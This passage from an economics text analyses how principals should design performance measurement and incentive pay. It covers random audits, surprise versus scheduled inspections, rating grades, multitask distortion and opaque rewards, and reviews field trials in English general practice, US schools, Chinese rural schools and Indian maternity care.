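If the principal measures the proxy with a probability of 0.05, the pay rate in the example would be 20 on measured occasions, and a typical deviation of 2 would gain or cost the agent 40. If he has only 10 to lose, the principal can't collect the other 30, and the threat of losing more than 10 gives him no extra reason to work.

Large payments also make the mean–variance approximation unreliable. With the exponential utility function from the one-task model, a pay rate of 2 on half the occasions carries a risk premium of 7.3, not the 4 that the approximation gives. But the agent also works as if the expected rate were nearly 2, because the occasions when he could lose heavily matter most to him. The principal can therefore cut the pay rate on measured occasions to 1.09 and still get the effort she wanted, for a total cost of 5.8. By measuring even more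 rarely, she could bring the cost as close to zero as she liked. This is another form of Mirrlees's extreme penalty, and it relies on losses that nobody could pay. Georgiadis and Szentes (2020), in *Optimal Monitoring Design*, rule out such schemes by assuming a minimum wage.

The agent must also trust the principal to measure and to pay. She owes the most after an exceptionally good result, which gives her a reason to dispute it or lie about the draw. Even an honest principal may be tempted not to measure. As Georgiadis and Szentes point out, she already knows how hard the agent works if the contract is effective, so she has to commit in advance to collecting the information. In a dissertation by Khalil, the principal can't make that commitment and decides only after production whether to audit. How often she audits then depends on how often the agent misreports, since she would have no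 reason to audit an agent who never did. A public draw would help, because the agent could see whether she had kept her promise.

### Surprise inspections and scheduled reviews

Random measurement also works only if the agent doesn't know the result of the draw when he acts. If he can wait until he knows, he will manipulate only on measured occasions, when the rate is *b*/*q*. The cost of manipulation in the surplus formula then rises from 1/*c*ₘ to 1/(*qc*ₘ), so measuring half as often doubles it. Real work can suffer too. Varas et al., in *Optimal Dynamic Monitoring*, mention a restaurant that cleans up for an announced inspection and is less careful about hygiene the rest of the time. They cite evidence from Jin and Leslie that random inspections improve restaurant hygiene.

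But surprise isn't always best. An earlier version of that paper, *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2023), models a regulator who inspects a firm whose quality drifts over time and depends partly on hidden effort. If the regulator inspects only to give the firm an incentive, the timing should be purely random. If the firm has little temptation to neglect quality and the regulator values the information itself, fixed dates tend to be better. In the model in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), where the agent can report his own failures, the principal can achieve maximum compliance by inspecting at predictable intervals. A practical advantage of a fixed schedule is that the agent notices at once when the principal skips an inspection.

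### How finely to sort performance

Sometimes the data already exist but are expensive to analyse. Call centres can record every conversation, but running speech-analysis software on the recordings takes computing power. In Li and Yang's *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology* (2020), the principal chooses both the ratings and the pay attached to each. Monitoring costs more when the ratings carry more information, so rating workers "excellent, satisfactory or poor" costs more than rating them "satisfactory or poor".

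In their model with one agent who either works or shirks, the best system ranks all possible results by how strongly they indicate that the agent worked, then divides the ranking into grades. It needs only one scale, even if it uses many features of a call.

One of their examples shows how little the finer grades may add. The agent's utility is the square root of his wage, the wage can't be negative, and the index of evidence, 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, is spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2 if he works. If working costs him 1 unit of utility, their formula for the lowest expected wage bill gives:

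| Number of grades | Best cut points | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.30 | 25 |
| Unlimited | none | 24 |

With two grades, the principal pays 81 to the top third of results and nothing to the rest. This scheme costs only 12.5% more in wages than one that uses every detail in the data. A third grade is worth adding if it costs less than 2, and all further grades together are worth at most 1.

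Li and Yang also argue that larger organisations should switch from rating individuals to rating groups as monitoring becomes more expensive. They note that this is consistent with Bloom and Reenen's finding that firms with less access to information technology use more group evaluation. When an agent has several tasks, the principal should spend more on assessing the ones the agent is more inclined to shirk. A shop that gets better scanner data on how quickly its cashiers work may therefore need to reconsider how much it spends on assessing their warmth toward customers.

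### When to stop collecting evidence

Georgiadis and Szentes consider a principal who has no free data. She pays a constant price per moment to watch a noisy record that rises on average at a rate equal to the agent's effort, and she decides at each moment whether to keep watching.

Pay depends only on the score, which is the amount by which the record exceeds what the target effort would produce on average. Under the main assumptions, the principal should stop measuring when the score reaches an upper or a lower threshold. The agent gets a bonus at the upper threshold and only his base wage at the lower one.

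Suppose the thresholds are +3 and −1. An agent who supplies the target effort has an average score of zero, so he reaches +3 first with probability 1/4. The expected observation time equals the variance of the final score, which is 9/4 + 3/4 = 3. If the principal instead watched for exactly 3 units of time, the average cost would be the same, but the final score could take any value, and the best contract would set a different wage for each.

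This may help explain why single bonuses are common in consulting and banking, and why some employers vary wages little but dismiss poor performers. Holmström and Milgrom object to bonus targets because agents adjust their effort as results come in. That objection does not apply here because the agent chooses his effort once, before the evaluation.

The result also depends on how risk-averse the agent is. If he is only mildly risk-averse (a coefficient of relative risk aversion below one half), the principal can bring the cost of employing him as close as she likes to what it would be if she could see his effort. She does this by offering a very large bonus that he very rarely receives. This is the same strategy as measuring rarely and paying more, and it also works only if she can pay the bonus.

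### Buying a measure of neglected work

A principal may also buy information to correct how an agent divides effort among tasks. A factory can count its output almost for free, but it may need a testing machine to measure quality. Thiele's *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (2007) studies this choice with a risk-neutral agent whose pay can't fall below zero, so additional measures are useful only if they improve congruity.

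If the first-best surplus is 1, Thiele's formulas give the principal a profit of half the congruity and the agent a gain of a quarter of it. Raising congruity from 0.5 to 0.8 is therefore worth 0.15 to her and 0.075 to him. The agent gains because the principal offers a larger bonus when the measure is better. She would refuse to pay 0.20 for the improvement, although it is worth 0.225 to the two of them together.

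Thiele finds that the principal should spend more on extra measures when the free one is less congruent. This result follows partly from the model's assumption that the same spending corrects a badly distorted measure more than a slightly distorted one. The model also assumes that the free measure has a congruity of at least 0.5.

The principal could instead hire a supervisor to collect the information. But she can't observe how carefully the supervisor checks the work, so she has to pay for the supervisor's incentives as well as the agent's. Delegation is worthwhile if the supervisor can measure performance much more cheaply than she can. If she can judge the supervisor's diligence accurately enough, delegation becomes more attractive as the free measure becomes less congruent.

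### Rewarding a task chosen at random

In the calculations so far, randomness saves money on measurement but adds risk. With several tasks, the risk itself can improve the agent's behaviour. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which parts the examination would cover.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model an agent with two tasks that compete for his effort. He knows which task he finds easier, but the principal does not. She wants him to balance his effort between the two. If she announces equal pay rates, he works only on the easier task. They prove that even a menu of announced linear contracts can't make both types of agent work on both tasks.

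She can instead commit to a coin toss that decides which task will earn the higher rate. An agent who has neglected one task now risks a low payment, and if he is risk-averse he protects himself by balancing his effort. In the simplest case, the chosen task pays *b* and the other pays nothing. If the harder task costs him λ times as much per unit, the gap between his efforts is

ln(λ)/(*rb*),

as long as he works on both.

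For example, let λ = 1.2, *b* = 1, *r* = 4 and σ² = 0.02, with independent noise. The agent puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. If the principal instead announced a rate of 0.45 on each task, the agent would work just as hard overall, but would put 0.45 units into the easier task and none into the harder one. The coin toss adds only 0.001 to the risk premium, because his efforts are well balanced. Paying on one measure instead of spreading the reward over two adds more, raising the premium for noise from 0.017 to 0.040. But the principal has to measure only the task that the coin selects, which halves the number of measurements.

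Opaque schemes are worse than transparent ones if the principal knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent is not risk-averse enough to balance his effort, or if she cares less about balance than he cares about which task he does. Opaque schemes depend less on trust than random measurement does. Ederer and colleagues find the same behaviour when the principal chooses the rewarded task at the same time as the agent chooses his effort. If she chooses after seeing the results, he balances his effort even more, because she will tend to reward the task he neglected.

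### Announcing what will be on the test

Secrecy can also discourage people from trying. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares an examiner who can test only part of a subject to police who can patrol only part of a road. He concludes that the best rules depend on how hard learning is and how much monitoring costs, and that the examiner should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard.

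Suppose a course has ten topics, the test covers two, and a student gains 10 for each tested topic they know. If the teacher keeps the topics secret, learning any one of them is worth 2 on average. If the teacher announces them, the two tested topics are worth 10 each and the rest nothing:

| Cost of learning a topic | Topics learned if secret | Topics learned if announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
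| 5 | 0 | 2 |

Under secrecy, the average reward per topic is too low to motivate the second student. Raising the reward from 10 to 50 would solve this, because each topic would again be worth 10 on average and both students would learn all ten topics. The teacher has to choose between secrecy and disclosure only because the reward is limited.

In a related result, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that a police force trying to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance. For example, some drivers will ignore a small chance of being caught speeding but slow down when the chance is high.

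### One costly measure or ten cheap ones

The example with ten causes can show how a principal should spend a measurement budget. As before, she can pay on one noisy proxy that the agent can manipulate, or on ten more accurate measures that he cannot. Suppose it costs 2 to measure the proxy and 0.1 to measure each cause. If the budget is too small to measure everything every time, she measures at random and raises the pay rate to compensate. In the mean–variance approximation, the surplus before subtracting the budget is:

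| Budget | Ten cheap measures | One costly proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.33 |

For budgets up to 1, the proxy's advantage is small and depends on how much the proxy costs to measure. If it cost 3, a budget of 1 would produce a surplus of only 2.17. Even at the original price of 2, the advantage at a budget of 1 disappears if the agent can find out, before he decides how much to manipulate, whether the principal will measure.

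With a larger budget of 2, she can combine the two by measuring all ten causes every time and the proxy half the time, which yields 3.39. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) describes such a combination, in which a bank pays a loan officer a commission on each loan and inspects approved loans at random. If an inspection shows that the officer did not evaluate the borrower properly, the bank reduces the officer's pay.

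However, random measurement saves only the cost of each use. A laboratory or a trained inspector may cost almost as much to keep available as to use every day. If equipment for the proxy takes 0.3 of a budget of 1, the principal can afford to measure it only 35% of the time. The surplus is then 2.23, and she does better with the ten cheap measures.

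## What happens when people are paid on many measures, or on one?

Companies that hire outside firms to run their computer systems usually want to cut costs, and some also want better service. Costs are easier to measure than quality, so these contracts are a good way to test the multitask model, as Fitoussi and Gurbaxani did in *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement*.

As the model predicts, companies offered weaker incentives for a measurable goal when the contract also had goals that were harder to measure. The homeowner who protects the quality of the work by not offering a deadline bonus does the same. Contracts that emphasised hard-to-measure goals also used more performance metrics. To the researchers' surprise, satisfactory outcomes became less common as the number of metrics rose.

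Fitoussi and Gurbaxani explain this with multitask theory, and many metrics can do harm in the model. In the earlier example of ten tasks that compete for the same hours, paying on all ten created less surplus than paying on one. But like the sales-force studies, this is a correlation among contracts that firms designed for themselves. If difficult projects attract more metrics and also fail more often, contracts with many metrics will have worse results even when the metrics are harmless. Suppose 80% of cost-cutting projects and 50% of quality projects succeed, whatever the contract:

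| Type of project | Few metrics | Many metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting | 64 of 80 succeed | 16 of 20 succeed |
| Quality improvement | 10 of 20 succeed | 40 of 80 succeed |
| All projects | 74% succeed | 56% succeed |

The metrics have no effect here, but the overall success rate is 18 percentage points lower for projects with many metrics. To isolate the effect of the metrics, researchers would need to compare equally difficult projects or assign the number of metrics at random.

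### England's family doctors

The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) pays family doctors' practices for points they earn on a list of indicators. *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026), from the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, describes it as a voluntary annual scheme. The scheme had 146 indicators when it began in 2004. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) lists 43, worth 582 points in total. The largest, for cholesterol control, is worth 44 points, and the four smallest are worth 3 each.

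Just over a third of the points depend on patients' blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. Most of the rest are for things the practice does, such as tests, reviews, prescriptions and vaccinations. The scheme therefore pays on some causes of good health and on some proxies for it.

The scheme measures more things than it has indicators. A new diabetes indicator, for example, combines eight checks, including a foot examination and a kidney test, and a patient counts towards the practice's payment only after having all eight.

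However, a practice may have no incentive to improve on many of the 43 indicators. Points rise in a straight line between a lower and an upper threshold and don't change outside that range. For the measles vaccine at 18 months, the thresholds are 86% and 96%, and the indicator is worth 18 points. A practice that raised its rate from 50% to 60% would have earned nothing under the old rules.

Since April 2026, practices can earn points on the three childhood vaccination indicators for improving on their own two-year average instead. In NHS England's example, the practice that goes from 50% to 60% now gets 5 points. It still has a weaker incentive than a practice between the thresholds, because it earns 1 point for each further percentage point of children vaccinated, rather than 1.8.

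In 2014 the health service stopped paying for some indicators. Mark Minchin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018 that recorded performance fell immediately on all twelve dropped indicators they examined, but hardly changed on six that the scheme had kept. Within a year, recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure was 62 percentage points below its earlier trend, and thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid were 12 points below theirs.

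Doctors may have kept giving advice without recording it, so the drop in thyroid tests, which enter the record automatically, is better evidence that care changed. Practices across the country lost the incentives at the same time, so no practices kept them to serve as a comparison. The results give little support to the idea that a shorter list frees effort for what remains on it. If the dropped indicators had been taking effort from the other six, performance on those six should have risen, unless it was already close to its limit.

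### Paying for mathematics and losing ground elsewhere

A randomised experiment in Houston gives more direct evidence about work that a contract leaves out. In *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, Fryer, Devi and Holden (2016) paired 50 schools by past test scores and chose one from each pair at random. In the 2010–11 school year, fifth-graders at the chosen schools earned $2 for each objective they mastered in a mathematics software program. Their parents earned another $2 per objective and $20 for each meeting with a teacher, and the teachers earned $6 per meeting.

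Pupils at these schools mastered about two and a half times as many objectives as pupils at the other schools. The table gives the effects on their test scores in standard deviations. A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| Test | Effect |
|---|---|
| State mathematics test | +0.076 |
| State reading test | −0.039 (not significant) |
| National reading test | −0.044 |
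| National science test | −0.085 |
| National social studies test | −0.055 |

Combining the tests gives a gain of 0.053 in mathematics and a loss of 0.059 in the other subjects. A school district that cared equally about every subject would have gained nothing from the $875,000 in incentive payments.

The averages combine very different results for strong and weak pupils. The strongest fifth gained 0.18 in mathematics and lost nothing in other subjects. The weakest fifth also mastered many more objectives, but they did no better on mathematics tests and lost 0.11 in the other subjects. Two years after the payments stopped, the strongest pupils were 0.33 ahead in mathematics and the weakest were 0.14 behind in the other subjects. The extra mathematics may have tired the weaker pupils more, in which case the interaction *C*₁₂ in the 1991 model was larger for them.

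The losses in reading came mainly from classes where different teachers taught the two subjects, so teachers moving lesson time from reading to mathematics cannot be the whole explanation. Parents seem to have contributed to the shift, since they became more likely to ask about mathematics homework than about reading.

The mathematics gain was small partly because the software was a distorted measure of what the state tested. Only 105 of its 152 objectives matched the state's standards, and 91 of those 105 covered just three of the test's six sections. Scores rose by 0.11 on those three sections and by a statistically insignificant 0.03 on the others.

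### Five measures in Washington

In Washington, DC, the same researchers paid only the pupils, but on five measures at once. They randomly selected 17 of 34 schools with pupils in the sixth to eighth grades, and ran the scheme for two years from 2008. Every school in the scheme rewarded attendance and behaviour, and could choose some of the other measures, which included short tests, homework and wearing a uniform. Pupils could earn up to $100 every two weeks.

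Scores rose by about 0.14 a year in both mathematics and reading. Attendance, good behaviour and homework help with every subject, so pupils had little reason to neglect one subject for another. But their extra effort was mostly limited to what the scheme paid for. They were more likely to say they arrived on time, which earned money, but the official attendance count at 10 a.m. hardly changed. They were no more likely to say they generally worked harder at school.

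Fryer and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in Rwanda that paid clinics for a range of services and for their quality. Productivity rose by 20%, and children's health improved. Along with the Washington results, this is evidence that a contract with several measures can work well, though neither trial compared it with a contract that had fewer measures.

The Washington and Houston programs differed in more than the number of measures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that number. The Washington pupils were older and earned more than twice as much on average ($533 in the first year, against $227). Washington schools chose some of their own measures, and only Houston paid parents and teachers.

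Both experiments also had few schools. When Fryer and colleagues allowed for similarities among pupils at the same school, most of the average effects in Houston were no longer statistically significant, but the effects for the strongest and weakest pupils still were. In Washington, the first-year results remained significant, while those for both years together fell just short. The researchers had not planned in advance to test whether subjects compete for effort, which is another reason to treat the Houston result with some caution.

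### Paying head teachers to reduce anaemia

In rural China, researchers paid head teachers on a measure that is hard to fake, a blood test for anaemia in their pupils. Iron deficiency causes this anaemia, and can make children tired and impair their learning. *Do you get what you pay for with school-based health programs?* (Sylvia, Luo and colleagues, 2013) reports the results from 57 primary schools in poor counties of Qinghai and Ningxia.

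The researchers did not intervene in 27 schools. They gave 15 others a daily food subsidy for each pupil and information about anaemia. The last 15 received the same help, and their head teachers also earned 150 yuan for each one-pupil fall in the number of anaemic pupils in the sample. Head teachers earned about 2,500 yuan a month on average.

Haemoglobin, the iron-carrying protein in blood, rose by about 4 grams per litre among anaemic pupils in both groups of 15. These pupils' mathematics scores also rose by nearly 0.2 standard deviations in the group with only information and the subsidy. Their scores did not rise significantly in the group with the incentive, where the scores of pupils who had been healthy at the start fell by 0.20 to 0.29 standard deviations.

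The loss can occur even though better health should help pupils learn, because schools have limited time and money, and healthy pupils had little to contribute to a reduction in anaemia. Paying on the blood test could reward work on every cause of anaemia in the school, like the proxy in the example with ten causes, but it did not reward teaching mathematics.

Paying for test scores as well as for reducing anaemia might have protected mathematics, as grading essays protected the teaching of thinking in the earlier example, but the existing rewards for academic work did not. About a fifth of the heads in the sample said they could already earn a bonus based on exam results. Head teachers in China are also evaluated regularly, often partly on exam results.

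The estimates are imprecise because each treatment group had only 15 schools. About 20% of second-semester scores were missing. Across all pupils, the incentive schools scored 0.16 below the untreated schools in the first semester and level with them in the second, so the lasting harm is less certain than the early harm.

A larger trial tested how much the size of the payment matters. Luo, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Can Bureaucrats Really Be Paid Like Ceos?*, offered heads either nothing, a small payment or one ten times as large for each anaemic pupil who recovered. J-PAL's *Multiple Tasks and Multiple Rewards*, a summary by a research network that runs trials of social programmes, gives the payments as 12.5 and 125 yuan and the sample as 170 schools in three provinces. The researchers also randomly gave each school either a small or a large grant, which the head could spend on anything:

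| Incentive | Grant | Effect on anaemia among pupils anaemic at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | Small | 36% still anaemic |
| Small | Small | No significant change |
| Large | Small | 13.8 percentage points lower |
| None | Large | 14.5 percentage points lower |
| Large | Large | No better than the large grant alone |

The small payment may have been too low to overcome the fixed cost of incentives. The large grant was about as effective as the large payment but cost roughly twice as much per case of anaemia avoided.

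The heads also acted on causes outside the school. Under the large payment, children ate more meat and vegetables at home, and Luo and colleagues conclude that heads had persuaded parents to change their children's diets, though the contract did not mention diets at home. A scheme that paid heads for handing out vitamin pills would have given them no reason to talk to parents.

That is the clearest example in these trials of payment on one proxy leading people to work on several causes of an outcome. However, every head had been trained on the causes of anaemia and the foods that prevent it, so the trial does not show what heads would have done without that knowledge.

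### Paying for good care or for healthy mothers

A trial in the Indian state of Karnataka compared pay for causes with pay for outcomes. Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, recruited private doctors who delivered babies in rural areas and randomly assigned them to three groups. After a few had dropped out, 135 remained:

- 38 had an *input contract*, which paid for following international guidelines in five areas of care: pregnancy, childbirth, newborn care, and advice to mothers about their own health and their babies' health afterwards.
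- 53 had an *output contract*, which paid for low rates of heavy bleeding after birth, infection, pre-eclampsia (a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy) and newborn deaths.
- 44 had no incentive pay.

Both incentive contracts could pay up to about 150,000 rupees, then worth around $2,700. The researchers judged both care and health by interviewing 2,895 mothers soon after they gave birth, because doctors had a reason to report good results and tend to underestimate blood loss.

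In the group without incentives, 36.5% of mothers had heavy bleeding, the outcome that doctors can do most to prevent. The rate was 8.4 percentage points lower under the input contract and 7.4 points lower under the output contract, and the difference between the two contracts was too small to distinguish from zero. Doctors under both contracts were more likely to stock drugs that reduce bleeding. Neither contract significantly changed the other three outcomes.

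Doctors earned an average of 56,812 rupees under the output contract and 13,850 under the input contract. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may be a risk premium, since luck affects patients' health more than it affects whether a doctor follows guidelines.

The payment schedules suggest a simpler explanation. The researchers set the payments before they knew how much doctors could improve. The output contract paid 850 rupees for each percentage point that the heavy bleeding rate was below 35%, so a fall of 7.4 points was worth only about 6,300 rupees. A doctor also received 15,000 rupees if no newborn patient died. Most of the money must therefore have gone to doctors for results that the contract had not measurably changed. As the researchers say, a less generous output contract might have worked as well.

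The output contract did lead doctors to give mothers less advice about caring for newborns, although it paid for preventing newborn deaths. Before the trial, 35% of doctors had named these deaths as the hardest of the four outcomes to improve, often because they blamed what families did at home. Paying for a result has little effect on an agent who thinks he cannot influence it. Under the input contract, which paid for the advice itself, doctors did not cut back on it.

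Doctors could also have improved their results by sending high-risk patients elsewhere. The contracts said that anyone who did this would forfeit the payments, and surveys of nearby households found no sign of it. This makes real improvement a more likely explanation for the fall in bleeding, though mothers' memories are less reliable than measuring blood loss directly.

### Do agents know which causes matter?

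The case for paying on a downstream proxy assumes that the agent knows what causes the outcome. In Karnataka, whether doctors knew this seemed to depend on their training. Under the output contract, the rate of heavy bleeding was 9 percentage points lower among patients of doctors with advanced qualifications in obstetrics than among patients of other doctors. Under the input contract, qualifications made no difference. The better-qualified doctors were also 36 percentage points more likely to say they had tried new approaches if they had the output contract.

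Mohanan and colleagues had predicted this with a model in which less skilled doctors have mistaken beliefs about what works. An input contract makes those beliefs irrelevant because it specifies what the doctor should do. But the trial did not assign qualifications at random, and all the doctors received the guidelines, whatever their contract. In the journal version, *Different strokes for different folks?* (2021), Vera-Hernández, Miller and colleagues wrote only that the more qualified doctors "may have performed better" under output contracts.

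The example with ten causes shows how costly ignorance can be. An agent who knows only some of the causes puts no effort into the rest, so he responds as if they did not exist. If the principal sets the best pay rate for what he knows, the surplus from the proxy is:

| Causes the agent knows | Best pay rate on the proxy | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 2.89 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 2.46 |
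| 5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Ten separate measures yield a surplus of 2.50 however little the agent knows, because the contract lists the causes. In this example, the proxy is better only if he knows at least nine of them. False beliefs are worse than ignorance, since an agent who knows five real causes but works just as hard on five things that have no effect produces a surplus of 0.83, compared with 1.25 if he works only on the real causes.

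Training the agent can raise the surplus more than improving the proxy. For an agent who knows five of the ten causes, learning about the other five raises the surplus from 1.25 to 3.33. Removing all the noise from the proxy without making it harder to manipulate would raise the surplus only to 2.08.

Experiments with American schoolchildren offer a rough test. In the slides for a talk, Fryer (2022), in *The Power and Pitfalls of Education Incentives*, separates cities that paid pupils for inputs, such as reading books, from cities that paid them for results. Nevada Policy's *Student Incentive Programs in Harvard Study* (2024), a think tank's summary of work by Fryer and Bradley Allan, gives the average payments and effects. Apart from Houston, the cities were:

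| City and grade | What earned money | Average earned | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2nd | Reading books, at $2 each | $14 | 2.25 extra months of schooling |
| Washington, 6th–8th | Attendance, behaviour and three other measures | $533 | 1.78 extra months |
| New York, 4th | Test results, up to $25 a test | $139 | None detected |
| New York, 7th | Test results, up to $50 a test | $232 | None detected |
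| Chicago, 9th | School grades | $423 | None detected |

According to another set of slides, *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2022), the experiments covered more than 8,000 pupils in New York and more than 4,000 in Chicago, so a shortage of pupils does not explain the results in those cities.

We would expect this pattern if pupils don't know how to raise their test scores. A seven-year-old paid to read a book knows what to do, but a pupil paid for a better test score has to work out whether to reread the textbook, do practice questions or ask a teacher for help.

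But the comparison is weak evidence for that explanation, because the cities differed in much more than what they paid for. Pupils ranged from second grade to ninth, and the rewards came at different intervals. Fryer and colleagues list other reasons why incentives might not raise achievement, including poor teaching materials, a harmful shift of effort between tasks and less interest in learning for its own sake. They also describe the earlier experiments less favourably than the table does, writing that paying for books, test scores or grades had little or no effect on average achievement.

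By contrast, in one trial they cite, Behrman and others paid students for their results on a year-end mathematics test, and scores rose substantially. They rose about twice as much when teachers and school administrators could earn rewards too. Paying students for results can therefore work, and it may work better when the people who know how to teach the subject share the incentive.

When a principal pays for inputs, the principal rather than the agent must know which inputs work. In Houston, the researchers paid for work in a software program although two earlier randomised trials had found that the software did not improve results on an independent test. Pupils did far more of the work but learned little more mathematics. Mohanan and colleagues mention a similar result in rural India, where a programme got staff to follow more of a childbirth checklist but did not significantly improve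 the health of mothers and babies.

### The missing comparison

No study here changed only the number of measures. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani compared contracts that firms had chosen for themselves, and the school experiments changed both what earned money and who could earn it. There is stronger evidence that a narrow measure can harm other work. It comes from randomised trials in two countries, with children in one and managers in the other, and in both trials the neglected work was something schools already considered important. The evidence that paying for outcomes can affect unlisted causes of those outcomes comes mainly from the Chinese school heads, who had learned those causes before the trial began.

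According to the single-proxy argument, paying on one proxy that is hard to manipulate can achieve more than paying separately for many causes of the same outcome. None of these trials tested this narrower claim. The Karnataka trial came closest, but its output contract paid on four outcomes, one of which doctors could hardly affect. The trial in China compared paying heads for lower anaemia with giving them no incentive pay.

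Researchers could test this directly in the anaemia programme by paying some heads on blood tests alone and others on a list of inputs, such as vitamin pills handed out, iron-rich meals served and meetings held with parents. Both contracts should have the same expected payment, so that a difference in results would not simply reflect how much money was at stake. Researchers could first run a trial with small payments to measure how easily heads can inflate each input, much as Björkegren and colleagues did with phone use in Kenya.

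Half the heads in each group could receive training on the causes of anaemia. If the model is right, the training should help heads paid on blood tests much more than those paid on inputs. The researchers would also need to record every pupil's results in mathematics and reading, because one contract could reduce anaemia more than the other by taking more time away from lessons.
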